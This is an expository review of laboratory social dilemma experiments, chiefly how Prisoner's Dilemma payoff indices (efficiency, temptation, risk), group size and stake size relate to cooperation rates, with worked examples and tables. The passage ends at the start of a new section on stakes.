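# How payoffs, group size and the return on contributions affect cooperation in laboratory social dilemmas

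## What is a laboratory social dilemma, and which patterns are said to recur?

In a social dilemma, each person has a reason to act selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if all do so than if all cooperate. Common examples are tax evasion, the overuse of shared resources and climate change. Economists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas in the laboratory since the 1950s, mostly using simple games. Participants make a choice, usually anonymously and without speaking to each other, and are paid based on everyone's choices under a rule they all know. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) gathered 2,636 studies from 78 societies, with 356,283 participants.

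Many participants cooperate, even with a stranger they will never meet again. This conflicts with the idea that people simply maximise their own earnings, but a single cooperation rate doesn't explain why they cooperate. Experimenters can learn more by raising the gain from cooperating, or enlarging the group, and seeing whether the rate changes. If people cared only about their own earnings and reasoned without error, neither change should affect it.

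Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, call a game a social dilemma if it has exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one outcome with the highest total payoff, and every player earns more in that outcome than in the equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can earn more by changing only their own choice. Cooperating means playing one's part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, and defecting means playing one's part in the equilibrium. These terms describe choices, not motives, so a participant who gives away money out of confusion counts as a cooperator.

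In some of these games defection is also dominant, meaning that it pays more than any alternative whatever the other players do. A player who wants only to maximise their own earnings can therefore choose to defect without predicting what the others will do.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs describe the game: T for defecting on a cooperator (the "temptation"), R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. In their 1965 book on the game, Rapoport and Chammah added the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, a pair could earn at least as much in total when one player exploits the other as when both cooperate.

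Many experiments use a simpler version in which a cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b. With the values that Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, used, b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, a player's earnings are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c = 20 cents | S = −c = −10 cents |
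| Defect | T = b = 30 cents | P = 0 |

Defecting earns 10 cents more in either column, so it is dominant. The benefit b does not affect this gain, because a cooperator's b goes to somebody else. If b rose from 30 cents to 30 dollars, defecting would still earn 10 cents more. Raising c makes the gain larger but never changes its sign. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore remark in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that for players who care only about their own payoffs, the relative size of the payoffs "would not matter".

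In the simple version, T − R and P − S both equal c, so the extra money from exploiting a cooperator always equals the loss from being exploited. To find out which of the two deters people from cooperating, an experimenter has to set T, R, P and S separately.

### Public goods and shared benefits

In the public goods game each of N players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. What each member receives from one unit in the pool is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR, written ρ. With an endowment of 1, a player who contributes x earns

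1 − x + ρ × (the sum of all contributions).

The dilemma exists only when ρ lies between 1/N and 1. Because ρ is below 1, each unit returns less to the giver than it cost, and contributing nothing is dominant. Because ρ is above 1/N, each unit returns more than it cost to the group as a whole, and total earnings are highest when everybody contributes everything. (Experimenters could make the return curve upwards or downwards, but most keep it linear, which, as Capraro and Halpern (2016), in the conference version of *Translucent Players*, point out, makes the instructions easier to follow.)

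Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, gave each member of a five-person group 50 tokens. A token kept was worth one cent. A token in the pool paid half a cent to each of the five members, or 2.5 cents in total, so ρ was 0.5. If all five contribute everything, each earns $1.25; if nobody contributes, each earns 50 cents. A lone defector among four full contributors earns the most, $1.50, while a lone contributor among four defectors earns 25 cents. If ρ were 0.9, or the group had fifty members, a pooled token would still return less to its owner than the cent it would earn if kept, so the predicted contribution would still be zero.

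Group size works differently in the N-person Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator again pays c to create a benefit b, but the other N − 1 players share that benefit equally. A defector therefore earns b × (number of other players who cooperate) / (N − 1), and a cooperator earns the same amount minus c. Barcelo and Capraro kept b at 30 cents and c at 10 cents and compared two players with eleven. Each cooperator's 30 cents goes entirely to the other player in a pair, but is split among ten others, at 3 cents each, in the group of eleven. At either size, everyone earns 20 cents if all cooperate, and a player saves 10 cents by defecting.

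An all-or-nothing public goods game is an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma with cost c = 1 − ρ and benefit b = ρ(N − 1). Contributing one unit costs the giver 1 − ρ, after their own share comes back, and gives the other members ρ(N − 1) in total. Raising ρ lowers the cost of cooperating and raises its benefit at the same time, so an experiment that varies ρ cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Adding members at a constant ρ increases the total benefit of each contribution to others. In Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game, with ρ = 0.5, one cent contributed gives the others 1.5 cents in a group of four and 19.5 cents in a group of forty.

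"Larger groups" can thus refer to two different experimental designs. In a fixed-return design, N rises while ρ stays the same, so the total benefit of a contribution grows with the group. In a shared-benefit design, N rises while the total benefit stays the same, so each member receives less. A pure money-maximiser defects in both designs at every group size, but we have no reason to expect real people to respond to both in the same way.

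### The Traveler's Dilemma and price competition

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. An airline has damaged two travelers' identical suitcases, and each traveler claims a whole number of dollars between a minimum L and a maximum H. If the claims match, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, the traveler with the lower claim receives that amount plus a bonus k, and the other receives the lower claim minus a penalty k.

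Suppose claims can range from L = 2 to H = 100 and the bonus is k = 2. If both travelers claim 100, each earns 100. But if one claims 99 instead, he earns 101 and the other earns 97. The best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down to 2, where neither traveler gains by changing his claim. A traveler who raised his claim from there would earn nothing. The same reasoning leads to claims of 2 for any bonus above 1, whether it is 2 or 50. At a bonus of exactly 1, undercutting by a dollar gains nothing, so claims of 100 are also an equilibrium. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt varied the size of the bonus in a 1999 experiment.

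Bertrand competition, in which sellers compete on price, also pulls choices downward. In *Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000), two, three or four players each choose a whole number from 2 to 100. Whoever chooses the lowest number earns that many points, players who tie for lowest split the points, and everyone else gets nothing. Two players who both choose 100 earn 50 each, but either could earn 99 by choosing 99 instead. The temptation is greater with four players, who earn only 25 each if they all choose 100. For every group size, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 2. If the minimum were 1, two players choosing 2 would also be in equilibrium, because each would earn 1 and neither would gain by choosing 1.

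Raising the price floor is a slightly awkward case because it also raises the predicted price. Everyone is still predicted to charge the floor, so a higher floor should raise profits. In the experiment by Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2002), a floor lowered profits.

In these two games, unlike the other three, defection is not a dominant strategy. Against a claim of 100 in the Traveler's Dilemma, the most profitable claim is 99, and a claim of 2 earns far less. A money-maximiser claims the minimum only if she thinks the other player is also a money-maximiser, who thinks the same of her, and so on. So a high claim may reflect goodwill, or only a selfish player's guess that others will claim high too. A small undercut also reduces joint earnings only slightly. Claiming 99 against 100 cuts the pair's total from 200 to 198, while claiming 2 cuts it to 4. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no intermediate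 option, and one defection in the example above cuts joint earnings from 40 cents to 20.

### Playing once, with partners, or with strangers

The cleanest test of these predictions is a one-shot game, played once with a stranger, so that no future reward or revenge is possible. But participants get no practice. Experimenters can give them practice by having them play several rounds, but then it matters who plays with whom.

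When people play with the same partners throughout and know which round is last, money-maximisers are still predicted not to cooperate. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument holds only if every player is sure that the others reason this way. If some might not, a selfish player can profit by contributing early, to keep the others contributing, and stopping near the end. A change in payoffs may therefore alter people's strategies over repeated rounds without changing their willingness to help a stranger.

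Andreoni tried to remove the possibility of strategic play by reshuffling groups. In each session, 20 "Strangers" learned that a computer would form new groups of five after every round, while 15 "Partners" stayed in the same groups. If strategy explained cooperation, the Partners should have given more. They gave less, averaging 16.6 of 50 tokens over ten rounds, against 20.7 for the Strangers. Later work has not settled the matter. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists thirteen comparisons, of which five found more cooperation among partners, four found more among strangers, and four found no difference. Andreoni and Croson still consider random rematching the prudent choice for testing a one-shot prediction, which seems right, since it is easy to do and rules out an obvious objection.

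Even when participants are rematched, someone who was exploited in round one may be warier in round two. Experimenters can avoid this by having each person play several different games and revealing no results until the end, as Engel and Zhurakhovska did with eleven Prisoner's Dilemmas. But participants who see the payoffs change from game to game may feel that the experimenter wants them to react. Having each person play only one game avoids both problems, though it requires far more participants.

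### Measuring cooperation

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is measured as the share of players who cooperate. In the public goods game it is usually measured as the average percentage of the endowment contributed, which can mislead. In the tenth round of Andreoni's experiment, the Partners gave 11.6% of their tokens on average, but 70% gave nothing, and the nine who gave anything averaged 19.4 tokens, or 39%. Capraro and Halpern, citing one-shot experiments by Capraro, Jordan and Rand, note that contributions tend to cluster at nothing, half and everything. Contributions can also change across rounds, so a first-round figure is not comparable with a ten-round average. Andreoni's Strangers began at 25.4 tokens and ended at 12.2.

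In the Traveler's Dilemma, strictly speaking, only the highest allowed claim, H, counts as cooperation, so a claim of 99 out of 100 does not. Average claims are more informative. In price competition, the conclusion can depend on the measure used. In the last round of one of Dufwenberg and Gneezy's four-seller sessions, the average price was 13.9, well above the floor, but the average winning price was 2. Some sellers still asked for more than 2, but none of them sold anything.

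### Six regularities

Capraro and Halpern collected six patterns from the experimental literature to test their theory, in which players suspect that others may notice an intention to defect. The works they cite are not equally strong evidence. Participants played repeatedly in both Rapoport and Chammah's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and the public goods experiments of Isaac, Walker and Thomas. The evidence on group size in public goods games comes from Isaac, Walker and Williams, a meta-analysis by Zelmer, and a one-shot experiment by Barcelo and Capraro. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe provide further evidence on the marginal return.

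Capraro and Halpern seem to cite the wrong paper on the number of competing sellers. They cite a 2002 article on information disclosure in auctions, which appears to be the published form of Dufwenberg and Gneezy (1999), in *Procurement and Information Feedback*. That experiment varied what sellers learned about losing bids. The experiment that varied the number of sellers is the price game of 2000. The following sections test whether each of the six patterns holds.

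| Game | What increases | Reported effect on cooperation | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Benefit of mutual cooperation; cost of cooperating | Up with the benefit, down with the cost | Rapoport, 1965; Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2012; Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Bonus and penalty | Down | Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt, 1999 |
| Public goods game | Marginal return ρ | Up | Isaac, Walker and Thomas, 1984; Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe, 2007 |
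| Public goods game | Number of players | Up | Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994; Zelmer, 2003; Barcelo and Capraro, 2014 |
| Bertrand competition | Number of sellers | Down | Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2002 |
| Bertrand competition | Price floor | Down | Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2007 |

All six patterns give only the direction of an effect, so a theory can match the whole table and still be far off on how many people cooperate. The list omits the N-person Prisoner's Dilemma, where Barcelo and Capraro found less cooperation in the larger group, the opposite of what they found in the public goods game.

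## Do people cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when mutual cooperation pays more?

People cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more in almost every experiment that has varied the payoffs. The reason is harder to identify, because changing one payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma changes several incentives at once. For example, raising R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, increases how much more players earn by both cooperating than by both defecting. It also reduces what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Either change could be responsible for a rise in cooperation.

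### Measuring the incentives

The economist Friederike Mengel proposed three indices in 2018 that measure these incentives separately. Anatol Rapoport's K-index of 1967 combines all four payoffs in one number. The last column gives the values for a game with T = 600, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90.

| Index | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF (efficiency) | (R − P)/R | Share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that each player loses if both defect | 0.60 |
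| TEMPT (temptation) | (T − R)/T | Share of T that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator | 0.17 |
| RISK | (P − S)/P | Share of P that a player gives up by cooperating with a defector | 0.55 |
| K-index | (R − P)/(T − S) | Gain from mutual cooperation, relative to the gap between the best and worst payoffs | 0.59 |

Multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves all four indices unchanged, so they don't measure the size of the stakes. But adding a constant to every payoff changes EFF, TEMPT and RISK. If each payoff in the example rose by 100, EFF would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the differences between payoffs would stay the same. These three indices are therefore safer for comparing games within one experiment than for comparing experiments with different participation fees.

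The simple game with a benefit b and a cost c needs an endowment before these indices make sense. Without one, P is zero, so RISK involves dividing by zero and EFF equals 1 whatever b is. Suppose each player starts with an endowment e. Then T = e + b, R = e + b − c, P = e and S = e − c, which gives:

EFF = (b − c)/(e + b − c)

TEMPT = c/(e + b)

RISK = c/e

K = (b − c)/(b + c)

Raising the benefit, b, raises EFF, lowers TEMPT and leaves RISK unchanged. With an endowment of 10 cents, a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 30 cents, EFF is 0.67 and TEMPT is 0.25. If the benefit rises to a dollar, EFF becomes 0.90 and TEMPT 0.09. An experiment that raises the benefit-to-cost ratio this way therefore changes two possible causes of cooperation at once. Raising the cost, c, changes all three, lowering EFF and raising both TEMPT and RISK.

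But temptation falls here only as a proportion. Defecting still earns an extra 10 cents, and TEMPT drops because 10 cents is a smaller part of $1.10 than of 40 cents. If people think in cents, raising b doesn't change temptation, and the experiment is less confounded than the indices suggest. Mengel's indices depend on people judging gains and losses in proportion, which is plausible but still an assumption.

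### Experiments that raised the benefit or changed one payoff

Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, varied the benefit-to-cost ratio directly. They recruited 308 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant received 10 cents and chose how much to transfer to a partner. The experimenters multiplied each transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Each participant saw only one multiplier and made one decision, so nobody could compare games.

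Average transfers rose by about 2.4 percentage points of the endowment for each extra unit of the multiplier. Combined with the overall distribution of transfers, that slope implies that people gave roughly 58% of their endowment at a multiplier of 2 and close to 80% at a multiplier of 10, a fairly modest response to a fivefold increase in the benefit.

Across all the multipliers, 52% of participants transferred everything, 22% transferred nothing and 19% transferred exactly half. As the multiplier rose, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but the share giving half did not change reliably. Giving half is an odd choice in this game because it does not generally produce equal earnings. At a multiplier of 10, someone who gives 5 cents to a partner who gives nothing ends up with 5 cents, while the partner gets 60. When asked why they gave half, 24% mentioned fairness, 22% were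 hedging because they were unsure about their partner, and 15% expected their partner to give half as well. Capraro and colleagues conclude that these people were following rules of thumb and paying little attention to the multiplier. They had excluded 140 people who failed questions about the payoffs, so the remaining participants had at least understood the instructions.

Everyone in that experiment had a RISK of 1, because a person who transferred everything to a defector was left with nothing. As the multiplier increased, EFF rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and TEMPT fell from 0.33 to 0.09, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered.

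The same problem affects a cleaner-looking experiment. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made one choice in one game for real dollars. The payoffs T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1 stayed fixed, and R was 3, 4, 5 or 6.

| R | EFF | TEMPT | K-index | Cooperated |
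|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 60% |

Cooperation more than doubled, which is a large effect for a change of three dollars. But TEMPT fell by even more than EFF rose. Two of the four games are also not strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. With R = 3, a pair earns 6 dollars if both cooperate and 8 dollars if one exploits the other. With R = 4, the pair earns 8 dollars either way. A player who wanted to maximize the pair's earnings would have no clear reason to cooperate in those games. In the other two games, cooperation rose from 51% to 60% between groups of about 87 people, which is weak evidence of an effect.

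Raising P, the payoff for mutual defection, changes a different pair of incentives together. It makes mutual cooperation a smaller improvement on mutual defection, so EFF falls, and it makes being exploited a bigger loss, so RISK rises. In *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) varied P across their eleven games and found less cooperation as P rose.

Ahn, Ostrom and three colleagues came closest to separating the incentives in 2001. According to Gächter and colleagues, the four games combined a high or low T with a high or low S and kept R and P the same, so TEMPT and RISK varied independently while EFF stayed constant. Temptation had the larger effect, but participants learned after each game what their opponent had done, and those experiences influenced their later choices. In a second experiment published that year, the same five researchers varied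 R and P over six games. Temptation and risk had effects of similar size in that experiment, but EFF changed along with both.

### Mengel's comparison across studies

Researchers can also separate the incentives by comparing many experiments whose payoffs happen to differ. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, collected 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. In the 73 games played either once or with randomly changing partners, RISK best explained the differences in cooperation. TEMPT explained nothing more after she controlled for RISK and EFF, though it was the best predictor in games that the same pair repeated a known number of times.

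On LSE's business blog, Mengel argued that people mostly fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, so policymakers should try to make cooperation less risky before they try to make defection less tempting. Her example was the television show *Golden Balls*, where two finalists each choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants cooperate surprisingly often, which Mengel attributed to the low risk of splitting, since a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way.

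*Golden Balls* is not a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, though. P equals S, so against an opponent who steals, a player does no better by stealing than by splitting. And 2R equals T + S, because the pair wins the whole jackpot whether they share it or one of them takes it all. Several games in Mengel's collection depart from the usual conditions in similar ways, and her result depends on those games.

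Gächter and colleagues reran her regression, which estimates how cooperation changes with one index while the others stay fixed. Across all 73 games, the coefficient on RISK was −0.255, meaning that a game whose RISK was 0.1 higher had a cooperation rate about 2.6 percentage points lower. Seven of the games break the condition T > R > P > S, and in two of those, cooperating with a defector pays better than defecting. Without the seven, the coefficient shrank to −0.142. Another 30 games break the condition 2R > T + S. In the remaining 36, the coefficient was −0.045, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient on EFF was about 0.3 both in the full collection and in those 36 games.

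This re-analysis weakens the case for RISK but does not settle the question. The estimate is based on only 36 games, and its 95% confidence interval, from about −0.29 to 0.20, includes Mengel's original figure. The games also came from experiments with different instructions, participants and procedures, any of which could affect cooperation, so the obvious next step was to run controlled experiments.

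### Fifteen games for 62 students

Gächter and colleagues first ran a pilot with 62 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played fifteen games that met both conditions, in random order, and learned no results until the end. The experimenters then paid each pair for one randomly chosen game. Across the games, RISK ranged from 0.04 to 1, TEMPT from 0.10 to 0.49 and EFF from 0.04 to 0.98.

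Cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%. The rank correlation between EFF and cooperation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both ranked the games in the same order. The correlation between RISK and cooperation was zero. In one pair of games, T was £9.80, R was £5 and S was nothing. When P was £4.80, mutual cooperation paid each player only 20p more than mutual defection, and 37% cooperated. When P was 20p, 76% cooperated. In the regression, cooperation rose by 4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EFF, and neither RISK nor TEMPT had a reliable effect.

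Two of the games in the pilot had a K-index of 0.49, but 53% of the students cooperated in one and 76% in the other. EFF was 0.43 in the first and 0.96 in the second. The K-index is still a decent rough guide, as its rank correlation with cooperation across the fifteen games was 0.83. But because it merges the incentives, we can't use it to work out which of them people respond to.

The pilot had its own weakness. Only one pair of games differed in TEMPT alone, so it was a poor test of temptation.

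### Eight games that cross the three indices

For the main experiments, Gächter and colleagues built eight games, one for every combination of low and high values of the indices. R was always 500 tokens. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier version of the paper, that the low and high values are near the 25th and 75th percentiles of the strict Prisoner's Dilemmas in Mengel's collection, so they are typical of earlier experiments.

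| T | P | S | EFF | TEMPT | RISK | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
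| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

In the first experiment, 162 Nottingham students and 160 Mechanical Turk workers played all eight games online. Before each game, they had to answer eight questions about the payoffs, which made changes in the payoffs hard to miss. They also estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate. As in the pilot, nobody learned any results until the end, and one randomly chosen game counted for payment. Three students and 39 workers dropped out.

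Averaging over the table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, from moving each index from its low to its high value:

| Index raised | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF, 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| TEMPT, 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| RISK, 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

In the eight-game experiment, both students and workers cooperated more when EFF was high and less when TEMPT was high. The regression coefficients on TEMPT were −0.408 for students and −0.506 for workers, against 0.245 and 0.145 for EFF, and Gächter and colleagues describe TEMPT as the most influential of the three indices. But a coefficient gives the effect of a one-unit change in an index, and EFF varied over a range about twice as wide as TEMPT did. Across the values used in the games, EFF mattered slightly more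 than TEMPT for students and about half as much for workers.

About two-thirds of the students responded to the payoffs, cooperating in some games and defecting in others, while 25% always defected and 8% always cooperated. But around 30% of the students were inconsistent at least once, cooperating in a game with a high TEMPT and defecting in an otherwise identical game with a low one. Capraro and colleagues had only one decision per person, so they could not tell whether cooperation rises with the benefit because each person has a fixed threshold and more people pass theirs, or because each person becomes a little more likely to cooperate. Thresholds could produce these reversals only if they moved during the session. They may well have moved, since students became about 2 percentage points less likely to cooperate with each successive game, even though they had learned nothing about what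 anyone else had done.

The 2021 version of the paper reported only the pilot and this experiment, and its main finding was that temptation reduces cooperation. To check that people were not just reacting to seeing the payoffs change, Gächter and colleagues ran a second, pre-registered experiment in which 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played only one of the eight games, about 200 per game.

The effect of temptation disappeared. Its coefficient was −0.032, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about −0.25, was only half the estimate for workers who had played all eight games. EFF still raised cooperation, with a coefficient of 0.179. In the final version of the paper, Gächter and colleagues treat EFF as the one robust influence and advise anyone who can redesign the payoffs to increase the gain from mutual cooperation, whereas Mengel had advised reducing the risk.

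### How firm are these three findings?

Higher EFF raised cooperation in the pilot, among students, and among online workers, whether they played one game or eight. No other index did so consistently. Among the online workers, however, EFF raised cooperation mainly when TEMPT was low. For those who played one game, raising EFF increased cooperation by 14 points in both pairs of games with a low TEMPT, but by 3 points and zero in the two pairs with a high TEMPT. For those who played all eight games, the increases were 9 and 12 points when TEMPT was low, and the changes were +2 and −2 when it was high. Students cooperated more when EFF was higher in all four pairs, by 8 to 12 points.

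For online workers, a larger gain from mutual cooperation seems to have raised cooperation only when exploiting a cooperator was not very profitable. In the one-game experiment, the difference between a 14-point effect and an effect of 1 or 2 points is about two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But this pattern was noticed after the fact, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. The zero average effect of TEMPT also combines changes in opposite directions. When EFF was high, raising TEMPT lowered cooperation from 61% to 59% in one pair of games and from 64% to 53% in the other. When EFF was low, raising TEMPT increased cooperation from 47% to 56% and from 50% to 53%. There is no obvious reason why more temptation would increase cooperation, so some of this is probably noise.

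For the one-game workers, the experimenters labelled the two options A and B and decided at random which one meant cooperation. Cooperation was 31 percentage points lower when it was labelled B, a far bigger difference than any payoff produced. Most participants also expected the other player to choose A, whatever the payoffs were. Random labelling stops this from favouring one game over another, but people who choose A regardless of the payoffs shrink every measured payoff effect. Attentive people probably respond to EFF by more than the 8 points in the table.

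RISK appears to have a small effect or none. All four estimates, including the pilot's, were slightly negative, as one would expect if a greater risk of loss deterred a few people, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for the students still allows a moderate effect of about 7 percentage points over the range of RISK tested.

In the eight-game design, R was always 500 tokens, so EFF changed only when P did. A high EFF meant that mutual defection paid 200 tokens instead of 400. The design therefore shows only that people cooperate more when mutual defection pays less. Charness and colleagues raised R itself and saw a larger response, but TEMPT fell at the same time.

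Lowering P more likely raised cooperation by increasing the gain from cooperating together than by reducing the loss from being exploited. Gächter and colleagues kept that loss constant as a proportion of P, but it halved in tokens, from 220 to 110 in the low-RISK games. If the smaller token loss had raised cooperation, cooperation should also have fallen when S dropped from 180 to 40 and the loss grew from 220 to 360, but it barely changed.

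### Beliefs about what the other player will do

Payoffs could affect cooperation directly, by changing what people want, or indirectly, by changing what they expect others to do. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when they think others will. They may cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more because they expect their opponent to respond to the larger gain, even if they don't care about the gain themselves.

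People expect more cooperation when mutual cooperation pays more. Charness and colleagues asked participants, after they had chosen, to guess the overall cooperation rate, and paid them three dollars for a guess within five percentage points. The guesses rose with R and closely tracked the actual rates, as did those of another 199 people who read the instructions but never played. In the eight-game experiment, students expected more cooperation when EFF was high and less when TEMPT was high. People who cooperated in exactly four of the eight games put the chance of the other player cooperating at 61% in the games where they cooperated and 46% where they defected.

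Gächter and colleagues estimated how much of each payoff effect worked through these expectations. For EFF it was 37% among students, 23% among workers who played eight games and 15% among workers who played one. For TEMPT it was 21% among students and 15% among workers. Most of the effect therefore appears to be direct. These estimates assume that beliefs cause choices, but the influence could run the other way, since someone who has decided to cooperate may tell herself that others will do the same. Charness and colleagues think that both happen. Beliefs also don't fully determine choices. In Charness and colleagues' data, people with higher cognitive skills cooperated more than others even though they expected less cooperation. In the eight-game experiment, some people who always cooperated did not expect much cooperation in return.

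Having the players move in turn removes the second mover's uncertainty about what the first will do. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) used the same eight sets of payoffs with 138 Mechanical Turk workers, who stated what they would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated and if the first mover defected. Only 26% gave the same pair of answers in all eight games, half of them always defecting and half always returning cooperation. The rest changed their answers between games. Workers were less likely to repay cooperation when T was higher, so temptation mattered even when they knew they would not be exploited.

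Second movers were also more likely to return cooperation when S was lower, because defecting would then do more damage to the first mover. This may help explain why RISK had so little effect when both players chose at the same time. A low S gives players who expect defection more reason to defect, but it gives players who expect cooperation more reason to cooperate, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. Gächter and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in the 2024 paper. They suggest that the loss from being exploited matters only to people who expect the other player to defect, and most of those people would defect anyway. The experiments so far fit either explanation.

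### Why temptation might depend on seeing several games

Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation works through attention. A person who sees T rise from 600 to 800 between games notices the extra money that defecting could earn. A person who sees only one game has nothing to compare 800 with and may not find it especially tempting. Something similar could happen outside the laboratory, where prices and opportunities often change, so the eight-game result is not necessarily an artefact. But participants may also have wanted to please the experimenter, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

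One older finding is evidence against the idea that temptation matters only when people can compare different levels of it. Gächter, Lee and Sefton report that Clark and Sefton, in a 2001 experiment with players moving in turn, found that doubling T significantly reduced the repayment of cooperation, even though each participant saw only one set of payoffs. However, participants played ten rounds, with results after each, and doubling T also made exploitation more profitable for the pair as a whole than mutual cooperation, so the change was larger and messier than the one in the eight games. The conservative reading is that a moderate increase in temptation has little effect on people who face it once, but a very large one might still matter.

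### Whose gain counts?

In all these games, the two players earn the same amount when both cooperate. A larger R − P therefore means more money for each player, more money for the pair and a more valuable equal outcome. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept the payoffs T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1 from Charness and colleagues and found the same ordering, with cooperation highest when mutual cooperation paid each player 6, lower at 4 and lowest at 3. To separate these effects, they added a game in which mutual cooperation paid one player 4 and the other 6.

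In this unequal game, the player who stood to earn 6 dollars from mutual cooperation cooperated 36% of the time, against 34.7% in the game that paid 4 each, so the extra two dollars made almost no difference. The player who stood to earn 4 cooperated significantly less than in the equal game. If people wanted the pair to earn as much as possible, both players should have cooperated more in the unequal game, because mutual cooperation produced 10 dollars instead of 8.

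This may be partly because a player who stands to earn 6 expects the other to resent the unequal split and defect. When the players moved in turn and the better-paid player knew that the other had already cooperated, the better-paid player cooperated significantly more in the unequal game than in the equal one. A bigger gain from mutual cooperation seems to increase cooperation most reliably when both players share it equally, or when the player who gains more already knows that the other has cooperated.

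## Does the amount of money matter if the proportions stay the same?

The sums in these experiments are small. Capraro and colleagues gave people 10 cents, and the largest payoff in Charness and colleagues' games was 7 dollars. A sceptic could say that people cooperate because they have little to lose, and that they would defect if the sums were large.

To test this objection, we have to separate two meanings of "larger payoffs". Payoffs can become larger because cooperating creates a bigger gain relative to its cost, or because people play the same game for more money. Take the game with an endowment of 10 cents, a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 30 cents, and multiply every payoff by ten:

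| | T | R | P | S | EFF | TEMPT | RISK | b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 40 cents | 30 cents | 10 cents | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten times the money | $4 | $3 | $1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

EFF, TEMPT, RISK and b/c stay the same, but the cost of cooperating rises from 10 cents to $1 and the other player's benefit from 30 cents to $3.

Whether raising the stakes should change anyone's choice depends on why people cooperate. Suppose Anna values each cent the other player receives at half a cent of her own. In the first game, cooperating costs her 10 cents and is worth 15 cents to her. In the second, it costs $1 and is worth $1.50, so she cooperates in both. Suppose Ben would pay up to 50 cents to feel that he had behaved well, however much the other player receives. He cooperates in the first game and defects in the second. Models in which people choose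 with some random error also predict less cooperation at higher stakes, since mistakes become more expensive.

### One stake per person

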